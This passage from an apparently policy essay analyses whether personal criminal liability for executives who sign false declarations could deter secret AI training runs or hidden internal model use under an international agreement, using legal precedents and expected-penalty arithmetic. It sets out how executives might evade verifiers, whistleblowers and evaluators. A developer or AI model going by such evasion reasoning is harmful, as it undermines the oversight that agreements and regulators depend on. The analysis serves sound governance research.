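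Britain's Senior Managers Regime is a modern attempt at something similar. Since 2016, each senior manager at a British bank has had a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament also made it a crime to recklessly cause a bank to fail, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors have apparently never used it.

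In a 2020 survey by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of firms said the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime had improved how individuals behaved. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and nobody has shown convincingly that the regime reduced misconduct. Regulators have penalised few people under it.

One British case closely resembles a false declaration. In 2019 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, approved a letter telling the bank's regulator that he did not have a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Emails kept by Staley's former employer showed that the two had been close friends. The regulator, which had to prove only recklessness and not a deliberate lie, banned Staley from senior posts in finance and fined him £1.8 million. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1.1 million. Like Staley's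 former employer, cloud providers and chip suppliers might hold records that an AI developer cannot delete.

The case took almost six years from letter to tribunal, and Staley lost money and his career but was not imprisoned. A careful executive might therefore expect *c* to be fairly high for a ban and much lower for prison. A law could use both penalties, with a ban for signing recklessly and prison for a proven lie.

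### What could personal liability do to everyone else?

An executive who fears prosecution may decide to know as little as possible. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that managers practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while following formal procedures. The paper warns that AI companies could repeat the pattern with models used only internally, which regulators may never see. Requiring executives to swear that they made specific inquiries would partly address this, but they could still ask the right questions in a way that discourages honest replies.

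Ignorance is less likely to protect an executive who has a duty to take reasonable steps, as in Britain. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts for days. In 2023 regulators fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that a supplier was ready. They did not have to prove that he knew the system would fail. An AI law could similarly require a developer's head of computing to take reasonable steps to keep complete logs, and punish failure with a fine or a ban instead of prison.

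Personal liability may also send only subordinates to prison, as happened in the American cases over Volkswagen's software. Staff may have little choice about signing the sub-certifications that a chief executive later uses as a defence. Making the chief executive's signature compulsory would help, as would protecting anyone who recorded an objection in writing before signing. Lower penalties for junior staff would make it easier for prosecutors to win their cooperation.

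Some capable people might refuse the job. After India made independent directors personally liable for certain kinds of corporate misconduct, Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Nielsen found that more of them left their boards, especially at companies with greater legal risk. Companies can offer higher pay to compensate. The greater worry is that if cautious people leave, the post may go to someone who enjoys risk, or who believes in the company's mission strongly enough to go to prison for it.

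This problem is less serious if the executive has to swear only that they made specific inquiries. If someone is still unwilling to sign, the board ought to find out why.

### The commercial cheat

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a secret training run would raise its value by 1%, or $10 billion. The executive who must sign the declaration owns 0.1% of the company and so would gain $10 million. The expected penalty in the running example is only $6 million, so they would sign falsely. If the other numbers stayed the same, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50% to deter them.

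Evaluators who could see all the company's computing might achieve this. At a 65% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $13 million (0.65 × 0.5 × $40 million), so the executive refuses.

| Signer | Gain | *p* | *c* | Loss if punished | Expected penalty | Signs falsely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive, no evaluators | $10 million | 30% | 50% | $40 million | $6 million | Yes |
| Executive, with evaluators | $10 million | 65% | 50% | $40 million | $13 million | No |
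| Founder, with evaluators | $500 million | 65% | 50% | $1 billion | $325 million | Yes |
| Founder, with evaluators and strong evidence | $500 million | 65% | 80% | $1 billion | $520 million | No, narrowly |
| Executive hiding internal use | $10 million | 5% | 50% | $40 million | $1 million | Yes |

The founder in the table owns 5% of the company and would gain 50 times as much as the executive. But someone with $50 billion would also pay far more to stay out of prison, and the table assumes the founder would pay $1 billion. On that assumption, liability would deter the founder only if discovery and punishment were both likely. The $1 billion is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

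Secret internal use of a finished model is much harder to deter than a training run. It might take only five people and a few dozen chips, and if each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, *p* is only about 5%. The loss would have to exceed $400 million to outweigh a $10 million gain, and most executives would not consider any realistic prison sentence that large a loss. Better records of who opened the model's weights would help far more than a longer sentence.

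### The true believer

Some people who run AI companies think their technology could cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers that care about safety to be at the frontier. This does not justify breaking agreements or lying about it, but an executive at any company who believed a reckless rival was about to build powerful AI first might persuade themselves that they had a duty to carry out a secret training run.

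Money is a poor measure of *G* for such a person, so suppose they measure it in years of their own life. They would give up their remaining 40 years to be certain of preventing a catastrophe, and they believe the secret run would reduce its probability by two percentage points. The run is therefore worth 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 years, to them. With a 30% chance of discovery, a 50% chance of punishment if discovered and a five-year sentence, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × 5, or 0.75 years. This is less than the run is worth to them, so they would sign the false declaration, even though they think the run will probably make no difference.

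Even if discovery and punishment were certain, a five-year penalty would not deter anyone who thought the run would reduce the risk by more than 12.5 percentage points. A much smaller reduction would be enough for someone who also counted the lives of their children, or of everyone else. The oath itself may not help much either, because the business students in the earlier experiment kept telling lies that they thought helped others.

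A high chance of early discovery could still stop a true believer, for a reason that has nothing to do with punishment. The plan works only if the run stays secret until it is finished. If rivals find out halfway through, they will probably abandon the agreement and race, which is what the believer most wants to avoid. Let *B* be the benefit that they expect if the secret holds, *H* the harm if it comes out early, and *d* the chance that it does. They will go ahead only if

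(1 − *d*) × *B* > *d* × *H*.

If the harm from early discovery would be twice the benefit of avoiding it, a chance of early discovery above one in three is enough to stop a true believer. Evaluators and whistleblowers may therefore deter a true believer where the threat of prison does not, but only if they would expose the run quickly. An investigation that exposed it two years later could still support a prosecution, but the prospect of one would not change this calculation.

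### The run that a government wants hidden

Suppose a company's own government asks it to secretly train a forbidden model, perhaps for military use, while the company's executive signs declarations denying it. The government responsible for punishing the false declarations would then want them made. If the chance of discovery is 10% and the chance of punishment after that is 2%, the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.02 × $40 million, or $80,000. Refusing the government might cost the company far more than that in lost contracts.

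In March 2013 James Clapper, who then led the American intelligence agencies, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that it did. Clapper apologised and said he had misunderstood the question. Prosecutors charged Snowden within weeks, but they did not charge Clapper before the five-year statute of limitations expired.

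Snowden's case also suggests why *p* would be lower. If the run is classified, an engineer who publicly exposes the lie may go to prison. Even very large programmes can stay secret under these conditions. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a programme to make them that employed tens of thousands of people. Foreign governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats protecting whistleblowers from their own governments as a problem that any international scheme has to solve, and counts foreign intelligence agencies among the possible checks.

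A government can also protect a signer after a conviction. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, who had been convicted of defrauding investors and sentenced to four years in prison. A president cannot pardon crimes under state law, so a signer whose declaration was also filed with a state such as California would still face some risk of state prosecution. That might help if the White House merely liked the executive, but it would probably help less if the run were a national security project, because the federal government could withhold the evidence as secret.

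Regular declarations could still be useful if the executive is unwilling to lie, because the executive can stop signing them. Rivals would then learn that something had changed, though not what. Some internet companies have used this idea, known as a warrant canary. They state in each report that they have received no secret government orders, and remove the sentence if they do receive one. Reddit dropped such a sentence from a report in 2016, and its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment. It is legally uncertain whether an American government could force a company to keep publishing a statement that had become false.

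### Would a rival abroad believe the threat?

A developer in Shanghai has little reason to expect an American court to jail the head of a leading American AI company for deceiving a Chinese competitor, and a developer in San Francisco would have the same doubts about a Chinese court. If a foreign rival thinks that half of companies comply and that nine in ten violators would sign falsely, a signature raises its confidence that a company has complied from 50% to only about 53%.

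One reply is to rely on penalties that the rival government controls. If each executive's declaration also went to that government, and it made lying in the declaration a crime, an executive who lied could never safely travel there. This would matter more to someone with family, property or business in that country than to someone who never leaves home. But a hostile government might also bring false charges, and that risk would make honest executives reluctant to sign.

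Companies could put money within a rival's reach more easily than they could a person. Each could deposit several billion dollars in a neutral country and let arbitrators award it to the other side if its declaration proved false. Most countries, including the United States and China, have signed a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, but paying out a deposit would not depend on those courts. However, the penalty would again fall on the company rather than the signer, and someone would still have to show the arbitrators that the forbidden run had happened.
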